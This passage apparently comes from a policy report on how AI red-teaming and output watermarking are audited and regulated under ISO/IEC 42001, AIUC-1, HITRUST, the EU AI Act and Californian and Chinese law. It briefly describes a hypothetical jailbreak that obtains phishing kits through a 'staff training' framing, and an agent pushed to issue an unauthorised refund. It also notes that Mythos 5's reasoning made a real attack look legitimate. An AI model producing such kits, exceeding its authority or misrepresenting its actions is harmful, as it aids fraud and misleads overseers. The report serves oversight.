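ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company starts by defining the scope of its management system, meaning the activities and AI systems it covers. Pellworth might include its chatbot but leave out a tool it uses to screen job applicants. Customers should read the scope first, because the certificate gives no assurance about anything outside it.

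Within the scope, the company carries out two assessments. In the AI risk assessment, it identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem would be, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept. In the AI system impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. If a fraudster uses Pellworth's chatbot to empty a pensioner's bank account, Pellworth may lose nothing, and a company that counted only its own losses could rate the risk as low. The standard therefore requires companies to consider the impact assessment in the risk assessment.

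The company then chooses its controls, which are the rules, processes and safeguards that limit risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls, but the company can leave out those that don't apply and add its own. In a statement of applicability, it lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and excluded. Two certified companies may therefore have quite different controls, so a customer who wants to know what the auditor checked needs the statement as well as the certificate.

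The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor reads the documentation and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2, she interviews staff and inspects records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. A company with a well-written red-teaming procedure that nobody has used could get through stage 1 but should have trouble in stage 2. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. The yearly surveillance audits that follow cover only part of the management system, and the certifier reviews all of it again before renewing the certificate in the third year.

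### Where tests and marks come in

No control in Annex A mentions red-teaming or watermarking, so an auditor has to look for the evidence under broader headings.

| Part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Subject | What an auditor could ask Pellworth for |
|---|---|---|
| Control A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation of the system | Test plans, criteria and red-team reports |
| Control A.6.2.6 | Operation and monitoring | Signs that users have repeated the testers' attacks |
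| Control A.7.5 | Data provenance | Records of where the training data came from |
| Control A.8.2 | Documentation and information for users | What Pellworth tells users about the chatbot's limits |
| Control A.8.4 | Communication of incidents | The plan for telling users when something goes wrong |
| Clause 10.2 | Nonconformity and corrective action | What Pellworth did about a failure and its cause |

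Control A.6.2.4 uses "verification" and "validation" in the engineering sense, which differs from the one in ISO/IEC 17029. Engineers verify that a system meets its specification and validate that it suits its intended use. The control requires Pellworth to define and document how it does both, and to specify criteria, but lets the company choose the methods and criteria. Red-teaming is an obvious method for a chatbot, and an auditor could reasonably ask why a company that lists misuse among its main risks doesn't do any.

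The control on data provenance covers the data that goes into an AI system, such as the photo archive Pellworth licensed to train its image generator. It does not cover marks on the system's outputs, such as a C2PA manifest on a picture of a flooded high street. Pellworth could keep perfect records of its training data without marking its outputs, or mark its outputs without keeping those records. Output marks are relevant to the control only when one system's outputs become another's training data, for example if Pellworth collects pictures from the web and uses manifests and watermarks to identify the synthetic ones.

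The control on information for users comes closer to marking, but a line on the screen saying "you are talking to an AI" could satisfy it. To bring marking into its certificate, Pellworth would have to add its own control, such as "every image leaves our servers with a manifest and a watermark". If an auditor then found unmarked images, she would know that Pellworth had not followed the control. She still couldn't hold the company to a detection rate unless it had set one.

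### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

A certifier needs some technical knowledge to ask good questions about a red-team report. ISO/IEC 42006, the supplementary rules for certifiers published in July 2025, sets minimum qualifications for auditors (ISO, 2025). Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training on audits of AI management systems, and recent practice in auditing some type of management system.

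The team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. It must also be competent in the client's technical area, such as image recognition or language processing. The required knowledge includes risk assessment, data quality, bias and machine learning, but not red-teaming or watermarking, although a certifier could treat these as part of the technical area.

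These are modest requirements for someone who has to judge adversarial tests. An auditor with a year's experience of AI can check that Pellworth assigned every finding to somebody, but may not notice that all twenty testers tried the same trick. Lead auditors may also have less experience of AI audits than a client expects, because during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, at least three information-security audits can count in place of three AI audits.

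Clients pay for audit time, so certifiers could compete by offering shorter audits. ISO/IEC 42006 has a binding annex on how to determine audit time and another with worked examples. A certifier also may not do preliminary work for a client that would justify a shorter audit. Other rules keep the certifier independent of what it audits by barring it from recommending specific solutions for the client's AI systems, carrying out the client's internal audits under any name, or outsourcing the certification work.

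Red-team reports may contain working attacks, so a client may want to withhold them. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything as confidential or sensitive. If the certifier concludes that it can't adequately audit the management system without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't take place until they have arranged access. Pellworth could perhaps remove the exact wording of the attacks and still show the number of attempts, their severity and the follow-up. If it refused to show the report at all, a certifier would have good grounds for not going ahead.

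### A serious finding in a certification audit

Suppose that in September 2026, before the clean exercise on version 3.1, a red team made 60 attempts on version 3.0 of the chatbot, which customers were already using. In 12 of them, the team got a working phishing kit by asking for material for a staff training course. Pellworth's own rules give the company ten days after a severe finding to fix the fault, restrict the feature, or have a named director accept the risk in writing. In November, a certifier arrives for stage 2.

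The auditor might ask the following questions:

1. Is the chatbot in the scope of the certificate, and did customers use the version that failed?
2. Who received the report, on what date, and what did they do in the next ten days?
3. Did Pellworth change its risk assessment? If it had rated fraud as "unlikely to succeed", a success rate of one in five is hard to reconcile with that.
4. Does the impact assessment consider the people who would receive the phishing emails?
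5. Did anyone search the logs for customers who had made similar requests?
6. Why had earlier tests missed the fault, and could the same cause have hidden others?
7. How does Pellworth know that the fix works?

If Pellworth fixed the fault in version 3.1, found the cause and had testers try again in October, the finding helps its case. The auditor has seen the process deal with a real problem, which is better evidence than a procedure with no findings.

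If instead the report sat unread for two months, Pellworth has broken its own rule, and the auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The nonconformity is minor if it doesn't affect the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and the certifier can grant the certificate once it has accepted Pellworth's plan for correcting the problem. If the nonconformity is major, such as a general habit of ignoring severe findings, Pellworth has to correct it and the certifier has to check the correction before granting the certificate. If the certifier can't check the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2 before it can recommend certification.

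The hardest case is the one in which the director read the report, decided that a fix would make the chatbot refuse too many honest requests, and signed to leave the fault in place. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company's designated management accept the risks that remain after treatment, so the auditor can't refuse the certificate merely for disagreeing with the decision. She can check whether it is consistent with the rest of the management system. Even with the director's signature, the company must have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The auditor can also object if tolerating help with fraud is contrary to Pellworth's AI policy, or if the director never saw the impact assessment.

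The certifier can grant the certificate even if the chatbot still provides phishing kits in one out of five attempts, as long as the criteria allow the risk and the director had the facts.

The auditor may also never see the report, because audits rely on samples. If Pellworth has 40 test reports and the auditor picks five at random, she has a one-in-eight chance of picking this one. A good auditor would ask for the most severe findings first, or start from the risk register and work back to the tests.

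### Whether management certificates reward paperwork

Critics object that a company with a weak product can earn a management certificate if its documents are tidy, and the case of the director's signature shows that they are right. A partner at Sensiba, an audit firm, said that buyers now ask "questions that policies alone cannot settle". Sensiba has a commercial reason to say this, because it was announcing its provisional accreditation as an auditor for AIUC-1, a competing scheme.

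Defenders reply that a management system makes testing a routine that someone checks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to determine whether technical audits such as red-teaming are formalised, and whether the frequency and depth of the company's audits depend on a model's risk profile. Without such a routine, Pellworth might red-team its chatbot once before launch and lose the report when an employee leaves. The routine gives each finding an owner and a date, so an outsider can follow it from the test to the fix.

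Both points can be right, because the routine makes it harder to overlook a failure by accident but does much less against a company that knowingly accepts one. It's also unclear how much difference certification makes in practice. HITRUST, a US organisation known for security certification in healthcare, defends certification with its own figures on breaches among holders of its existing certificates. Those certificates cover ordinary IT security, and careful companies may be more likely to seek them, so the figures are weak evidence about management certificates for AI.

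### AIUC-1

One response is to certify the AI system and require regular tests of it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a private company, does this for AI agents through its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), describes the process. External auditors accredited under AIUC-1 assess the controls, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate.

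Under AIUC-1's July 2026 requirements, testers must attack the system at least quarterly, using methods such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and simulated malicious use of its tools. Third parties must also test at least quarterly for harmful outputs, invented answers and unsafe use of tools. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents.

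In AIUC's example, an agent might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor reviews the agent's permitted tools, transaction limits and action records, and a tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Doing both is useful because a limit that looks correct in the settings may still fail under attack. AIUC also prefers records of an agent's actions to the agent's displayed reasoning, which AIUC would treat as an unverified explanation. That fits the evidence from Mythos 5, whose reasoning made a real attack look legitimate.

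AIUC-1 has weaknesses too. The published requirements contain no numerical pass mark for the attacks. Sensiba says that an agent must undergo "thousands of adversarial prompts" before AIUC issues a certificate, but a buyer can't interpret that number without knowing how many succeeded and how many AIUC allows to succeed. For the gravest kinds of misuse (help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons), the main evidence for an agent's certificate is test results from the company that developed the underlying model.

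A bigger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team also works with clients to close gaps before the tests begin. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not do this, because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from recommending specific solutions to their clients. The external auditors add some independence, but AIUC still tests systems it has helped to prepare and profits when they pass. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

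AIUC-1 is unusual in covering marks. In its disclosure requirement, AIUC calls for labels, such as metadata or watermarks, that software can detect and read on any media or documents an AI system produces. The quarterly tests listed in the standard don't include trying to remove those marks or measuring how often a detector finds them. AIUC-1 could therefore support Pellworth's marking claim, but it would add little to the detection claim.

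### HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance

HITRUST certifies the security of an AI system only after a company has put it into use. The AI assessment, which has up to 44 requirements, is added to one of HITRUST's general security assessments because an attacker may find it easier to break into the server than to trick the model. Certificates last one or two years, depending on the general assessment.

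HITRUST requires a company to carry out security assessments, such as red-teaming, before it deploys a new model, before it makes major changes to the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. The company must also act on the results. It arranges the tests itself, and an external assessor checks a sample of the reports. Companies can rely on a supplier's certified work for many of HITRUST's requirements, but not for this one, so a firm that builds a product on another company's model has to test its own system.

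The pass mark applies to the controls, so a high score for red-teaming would mean that Pellworth tested on time and followed up, whatever the testers found. Tevora, a security firm that writes about the certification as a service provider, says the shorter assessments require an average score of at least 83% across the AI requirements. Pellworth keeps its model's design secret, so it would face 43 or 44 requirements. Based on the average alone, it could pass with zero on seven of them and full marks on the rest. Other HITRUST rules might prevent this, but HITRUST says that companies can pass with some deficiencies.

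None of the 12 topics in HITRUST's requirements is the marking of outputs. HITRUST leaves transparency, privacy and ethics to other assessments.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, runs a two-level programme called STAR for AI. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes level 1 as a questionnaire that a company completes about its own controls, with optional automated validation. No outside auditor takes part. At level 2, a company can extend an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (for information security) or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to cover the AI Controls Matrix, CSA's list of AI security controls.

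Buyers should check the date of a STAR for AI level 2 listing, because "level 2" has covered two kinds of assessment. When the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) launched the level in November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. CSA's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) now sets rules for certifiers that assess the controls as part of an ISO audit, including a maturity model for scoring how well a company manages each group of controls. A certifier's assessment is considerably stronger evidence than an automated reading of the company's own answers.

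| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | HITRUST AI security | STAR for AI, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | A company's AI management system | A specific agentic system | A deployed AI system and the IT around it | A management system, extended to AI security controls |
| Who tests the AI system | The company, or testers it hires | AIUC | The company, or testers it hires | The company, or testers it hires |
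| How often | As the company's own rules require | At least every three months | At least yearly, and before new models | CSA's programme description gives no interval |
| Pass mark | None for the AI system | No figure in the published requirements | Average control score of 83% in the shorter assessments | Maturity scores; no figure in the programme description |
| Marking of outputs | Only if the company adds a control | Yes, but without a set detection rate | No | Absent from the programme description |

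None of the four sets a maximum success rate for attacks. AIUC-1 comes closest to testing Pellworth's misuse claim, but a buyer would still need the test report to learn how the chatbot performed.

### The European standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the European Union's own standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission has reviewed such a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the review examines whether the text accurately reflects the law.

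The first standard to get through this process is EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers an organisation's processes, in this case those for meeting the AI Act's requirements.

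Most of the other standards are unfinished. Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a standard could skip its final vote if the comment stage went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition of a fast-tracked standard may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

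The published documents that Portail Qualité lists as major cover conformity assessment, data governance, environmental sustainability, quality management and the competence of AI ethicists. None is about watermarking or red-teaming. Adversarial testing could appear in the standards on robustness and cybersecurity, since the European Commission asked for standards to support Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and Article 15 deals with both. Article 50, which requires AI-generated content to be marked, is outside that range, so a standard could satisfy the Commission's request without mentioning watermarks.

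## What does the law require of marking and adversarial testing?

The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content took effect before a European standard for marking existed. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate, in a format that software can read, and to make this output detectable as artificial. Pellworth's marking and detection claims therefore describe things the law already requires it to do. Its misuse claim is different, because the EU explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most capable models.

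### The four tests in Article 50(2)

A provider's marks and detectors must together be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four terms. The last column of the table suggests evidence an assessor could ask for.

| Term | What the marks and detectors must do | Possible evidence |
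|---|---|---|
| Effective | Find the provider's marks and let people distinguish its output from other content | Whether ordinary users can find the detector and understand its answer |
| Reliable | Identify the output accurately in normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system makes | True-positive and false-positive rates on unedited files |
| Robust | Stay accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks | The same rates after editing, removal attempts and forgery |
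| Interoperable | Work across different providers' systems and techniques | Whether one query can find marks from several companies |

None of these definitions includes a numerical threshold. If a text detector finds 57% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, a regulator would have to judge whether a better result was feasible.

According to the European Commission, feasibility doesn't depend on a provider's own resources, so Pellworth can't excuse a missing watermark by saying it has too few engineers. The cost of a method does count, and providers don't have to adopt a technique that is still experimental. Companies will probably argue about whether a method is too expensive in general or only too expensive for them. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

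The marking duty doesn't cover source code and its comments, single words, captions, or messages that only machines read. Grammar corrections and translations are also exempt because they count as minor changes to the user's own text, but a summary needs a mark. Removing red-eye from a photograph is minor too, but inserting a person who wasn't there is not. Watermarks work worst on code and lightly corrected text, so these exclusions make the duty easier to meet. An auditor who samples 1,000 replies from Pellworth's chatbot and finds that 300 contain only code should leave those out when calculating the share that carry a mark.

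A provider can comply without recording a file's full history. The European Commission also says that marking and detection should not involve information about the content's creator. This gives some protection to people like the anonymous filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario, although it doesn't stop software from recording her name for other purposes.

### Deadlines and enforcement

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

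Suppose an auditor finds an unmarked picture that Pellworth's image generator made in October 2026. The picture isn't evidence of a breach if the generator went on the market in 2025, but it is if Pellworth launched the generator in September 2026. The answer is less clear if Pellworth put a new model into an old product that September. According to the amending regulation, a significant change in design ends the grace period for high-risk systems, but its explanation of the marking deadline doesn't mention such changes.

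Providers had to prepare from guidance that did not yet formally apply. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only once formally adopted, after translations were ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

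The fine for a breach can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If Pellworth is a small company with €20 million in turnover, it risks a fine of up to €600,000, while a company with €2 billion in turnover risks up to €60 million. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

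National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product law, supervise many providers. But where one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Pellworth does, the European Commission's AI Office supervises it instead. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. It doesn't have to approve a provider's marks before launch.

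### Two layers of marking

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting and more than 187 participants took part, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers of AI systems can sign the code's first section, as can companies that supply models or marking tools to others.

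Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues write in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online. Signatories therefore put digitally signed, time-stamped metadata in the file to record that AI made or altered the content, and also watermark the content itself in case the metadata is lost.

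| Output from Pellworth | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, sound or video | Yes | Yes |
| Long report exported as a PDF or Word file | Yes | Yes |
| Plain-text reply of more than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Plain-text reply of 200 tokens or fewer | No | No |

Plain text, which the code calls free-form text, has nowhere to put metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The 200-token rule is a compromise, since detectors in published tests at that length found between 39% and about 80% of marked texts. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may be lower and let providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, including journalists, researchers and schools. A school could therefore have a detector that an accused student can't use to check the result.

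A single layer is also enough for some closed products, such as a car's navigation system, if the output can't leave the device. A company may also use one technique for everything if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as two layers. Fingerprints or logs can supplement the marks but can't replace them.

Signatories also promise not to strip existing metadata from files that users give them, where feasible. If a customer uploads a signed photograph and asks Pellworth's system to change the sky, the system should keep the photograph's metadata where it can. Pellworth would have to forbid users from deliberately removing metadata marks, and it could not sell a tool made to remove marks.

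### Free detectors and signed results

A signatory must offer a free detector for every marking technique it uses. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the detector is expensive to run, but even they must give regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and some others unlimited free access. Where feasible, the detector must show whether a result comes from metadata or a watermark.

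Users can download a digitally signed detection result on request. It contains at least a hash of the tested content, an identifier for the detector and a time stamp. A newspaper could keep this with the picture and later show that it had checked that exact file on that date. The signature makes the result hard to fake, but a false positive would be signed too. The result doesn't have to include the detector's score or error rates, so anyone relying on it has to find those elsewhere.

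The code also requires that if Pellworth replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise earlier marks. If Pellworth goes out of business without providing a replacement, it must make the detector available to the authorities.

### What signatories have to test

Commitment 3 of the code turns the four legal terms into things to measure and applies them to all the layers together. Suppose 10% of Pellworth's pictures still have their metadata when they reach a news desk, and the watermark detector finds 94% of marked pictures. If the two kinds of failure are independent, checking both finds 94.6%. The metadata adds only 0.6 percentage points to the detection rate, but it gives a more certain answer where it survives. The gain would be smaller if the edits that damage the watermark also tend to strip the metadata.

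For reliability, Bontcheva and colleagues ask for error rates on unaltered content, including content that doesn't carry the provider's mark. The samples have to vary in length, size and subject and, as far as possible, come from outside the system's training data. This would prevent Pellworth from reporting one flattering figure for colourful photographs or 2,000-word essays.

To test robustness, providers repeat the measurements after ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, paraphrase, repeated translation, and printing and rescanning a picture. They then consider attacks in which someone removes a mark, alters it or copies it onto other content. Copying a mark onto a genuine photograph, for example, could make the photograph look synthetic. This is effectively red-teaming of the mark. It has the same weakness as other red-teaming, because the provider chooses which attacks count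 as plausible. The provider also does not have to involve outside experts.

The code sets no metric for effectiveness. A detector counts as effective if people can access it and understand its results, which providers may check with a panel of users. For the other requirements, the code uses phrases such as "low error rates" without giving a figure, so like Article 50(2), it sets no pass mark.

Interoperability has a deadline. Metadata already has suitable standards, and signatories must use them now. Watermarks don't, so a journalist with an unlabelled picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027 signatories have to implement at least one of these solutions:

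1. A standard access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors.
2. A publicly readable signpost in the content that tells software which detector to use.
3. A shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others.
4. Another solution that works comparably well.

The choice affects the error rate. If a journalist runs an unmarked picture through 20 detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, there is an 18% chance that at least one will falsely detect a mark. A signpost avoids most of these false positives by sending the picture to a single detector, although someone could forge or remove the signpost. Solutions that query many detectors would need each detector to have a much lower false-positive rate to be equally trustworthy.

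### What signatories have to document

Under Commitment 4, Pellworth must test its marks and detectors before putting a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that resemble real use. It may use its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist in the field. It must also train the relevant staff and correct faults that it finds or that others report with good evidence.

Pellworth must keep a general description of how it carries out the code's measures. If an authority makes a reasoned request, Pellworth must provide this description and access to its marking and detection tools, but not the detailed test results. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to report on performance but not to publish the report. An authority could still use its general powers to ask for the results, and would need to do so to judge an error rate.

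A company that uses a supplier's watermark may rely on the supplier's tests, but it remains responsible if the marks fail in its own product. It may also reuse existing compliance documents. Pellworth could therefore submit the testing procedure from its ISO/IEC 42001 files if the procedure covers what the code requires, but the certificate alone would not be enough.

### What signing is worth

According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission gave a favourable opinion on the code on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same on 9 July. Another firm, Reed Smith, reports that both bodies found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. This assessment of the code doesn't establish that any signatory has kept its commitments, and the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

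Harmonised standards have a stronger effect than codes of practice, because authorities must presume that a company following one complies unless someone shows otherwise. The European Union states that codes of practice under the AI Act "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Even a future European watermarking standard might not give Pellworth that presumption, because Article 40, which creates it, was written for high-risk systems and general-purpose models and doesn't mention Article 50.

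Signing still has practical benefits. The European Commission says authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the code and may treat fulfilled commitments as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that opts out of part of the code loses these benefits for that part.

A company that doesn't sign the code can use other methods but has to explain how they meet the legal requirements. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with the code's. If Pellworth used only a watermark for pictures, it would have to justify the missing metadata in its analysis, for example with test results showing that the watermark alone was robust and that other companies' tools could read it. Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their systems.

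As the European Commission insists, the code adds no legal obligations to those in the Act. But in practice, a company that departs from the code must explain how its approach compares with it, so the two-layer approach will probably become the norm for everyone.

### Adversarial testing of the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act explicitly requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. They must also evaluate the models with standardised, up-to-date methods. A model has systemic risk if it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, and the Act presumes this if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

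The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 covers this duty. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model and normally bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

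The provider decides in advance how much risk it will accept and uses the tests to judge whether the model stays within that limit. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the law sets no maximum number of successful attacks. This code gives no presumption of conformity either.

Pellworth's model may well be too small for Article 55 to apply. Even if the article does apply, a phishing kit for a small-time fraudster would probably fall below the scale of harm it is meant to address. Pellworth could therefore comply with Article 55 without testing the misuse claim it makes to its customers.

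Pellworth's image generator is subject to a rule that makes red-team evidence important. Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems with other purposes if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, even when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The regulation doesn't prescribe red-teaming, but it's hard to see how Pellworth could demonstrate that its filters resist circumvention without having people try to circumvent them.

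### High-risk systems and certificates

The AI Act requires formal conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. The amending regulation postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union says the delay was needed because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

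Pellworth's tool for screening job applicants is probably high-risk, but its chatbot is not high-risk merely because it can write text and make pictures. If Pellworth developed the screening tool, it will have to show that the tool is accurate, robust and secure against attacks, including inputs crafted to mislead it. Pellworth can carry out this assessment itself and then sign a declaration, which ISO calls a first-party assessment.

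Outside assessment is compulsory only in narrower cases. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state. For AI in regulated products, existing product law determines whether outside assessment is required, and the presence of AI does not by itself change that.

| EU rule | Applies from | What the provider must be able to show | Outside certificate |
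|---|---|---|---|
| Marking, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | Working marks and detectors | No |
| Ban on generating abuse material and intimate images | 2 December 2026 | Adequate safeguards, if such output is foreseeable | No |
| Most capable models, Article 55 | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | Evaluations and adversarial tests | No |
| High-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | A conformity assessment | Only for some biometric systems |
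| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | A conformity assessment under product law | Where product law requires one |

None of these rules requires a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or C2PA's Conformance Program. Such certificates may help a company organise its evidence, but a regulator doesn't have to accept them as proof.

Evidence for one duty sometimes counts towards another, most clearly in cybersecurity. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. No similar rule links the duties on marking and misuse. Pellworth could plan one exercise to cover both, but the report would need separate results for each.

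### California's two laws

California regulates marking and frontier models in separate statutes. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) passed in 2024, and a later law, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. SB 942 covers providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't cover text, so Pellworth would need to mark its pictures for California but not its chatbot's replies.

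Each picture, video or sound recording must contain a hidden disclosure that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata alone would be unlikely to meet that standard. The provider must also let users add a visible label and offer the public a free detector.

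Nobody has to approve the marks or detector beforehand. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a year-long violation could cost about $1.8 million.

California regulates what happens to a picture after it leaves the provider more strictly than the EU does. From January 2027, large platforms must check content for provenance data in widely used formats and let users see it. Where technically feasible, they also may not knowingly strip it. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. Because uploading a picture often removes its manifest, the Californian rule could help the journalist at the news desk more than a stricter duty on Pellworth would.

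SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

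The law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it doesn't prescribe a red-team exercise or require an independent audit. If a developer writes in its framework that outsiders will attack every new model and then skips the exercise, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, so a developer can reduce its potential liability by promising less.

### China's labels

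China's labelling measures and their mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect together on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the measures with three other government bodies. Unlike Article 50(2) and the Californian act, the measures require many providers to put visible or audible labels on their output, particularly where it could mislead the public. The standard specifies details of these labels. On a picture, for example, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side.

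Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The standard reserves a field for security information but doesn't require a C2PA-style signature, so a readable label can still be easy to forge.

Platforms have to check the metadata and tell readers what they find. If the metadata contains a label, the platform shows that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform detects other traces of generation, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These grades are more informative than a yes or no, but they aren't based on stated error rates.

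| | EU, Article 50(2) | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Visible label from the provider | No | As an option for users | Yes, in many cases |
| Hidden mark | Method open; the code asks for metadata and a watermark | Hard-to-remove disclosure | Metadata; watermark encouraged |
| Public detector | Yes, though the code allows limits for plain text | Yes | No |
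| Who checks | AI Office or national authorities | Attorney general and local lawyers, through the courts | The cyberspace administration and other authorities |

Chinese providers must also submit material about their labels when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment, so officials can examine the labelling before a service reaches the public. Users can ask for output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

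Pellworth could meet much of what all three regimes require with one picture file. The file would need a visible label and a metadata field for China, a watermark and signed metadata for the EU's code, and the system details California requires. Pellworth should add the visible label, the watermark and the Chinese field before signing the C2PA manifest, because if it added any of them afterwards, the file might no longer match its hash and a validator could report a lawful label as tampering.

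## Who can check the claims, and with what access?

The EU's AI Office can order Pellworth to open its chatbot to inspection. Newspapers, banks and private auditors have no such power and can use only public tools and whatever Pellworth agrees to share. With that access, they can easily check some claims about watermarks and red-teaming but cannot check others.

### What it takes to settle a claim

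When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, thousands of people argued about it online. Critics said that it would ruin code, that it secretly identified users, that it was useless because anyone could remove it, or that nobody could remove it. Nemecek and colleagues collected these claims, along with the company's assurances, and sorted them by who could settle each one: anybody with public tools, outsiders with the provider's cooperation, or an independent auditor.

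| Claim about a deployed watermark | What would settle it | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
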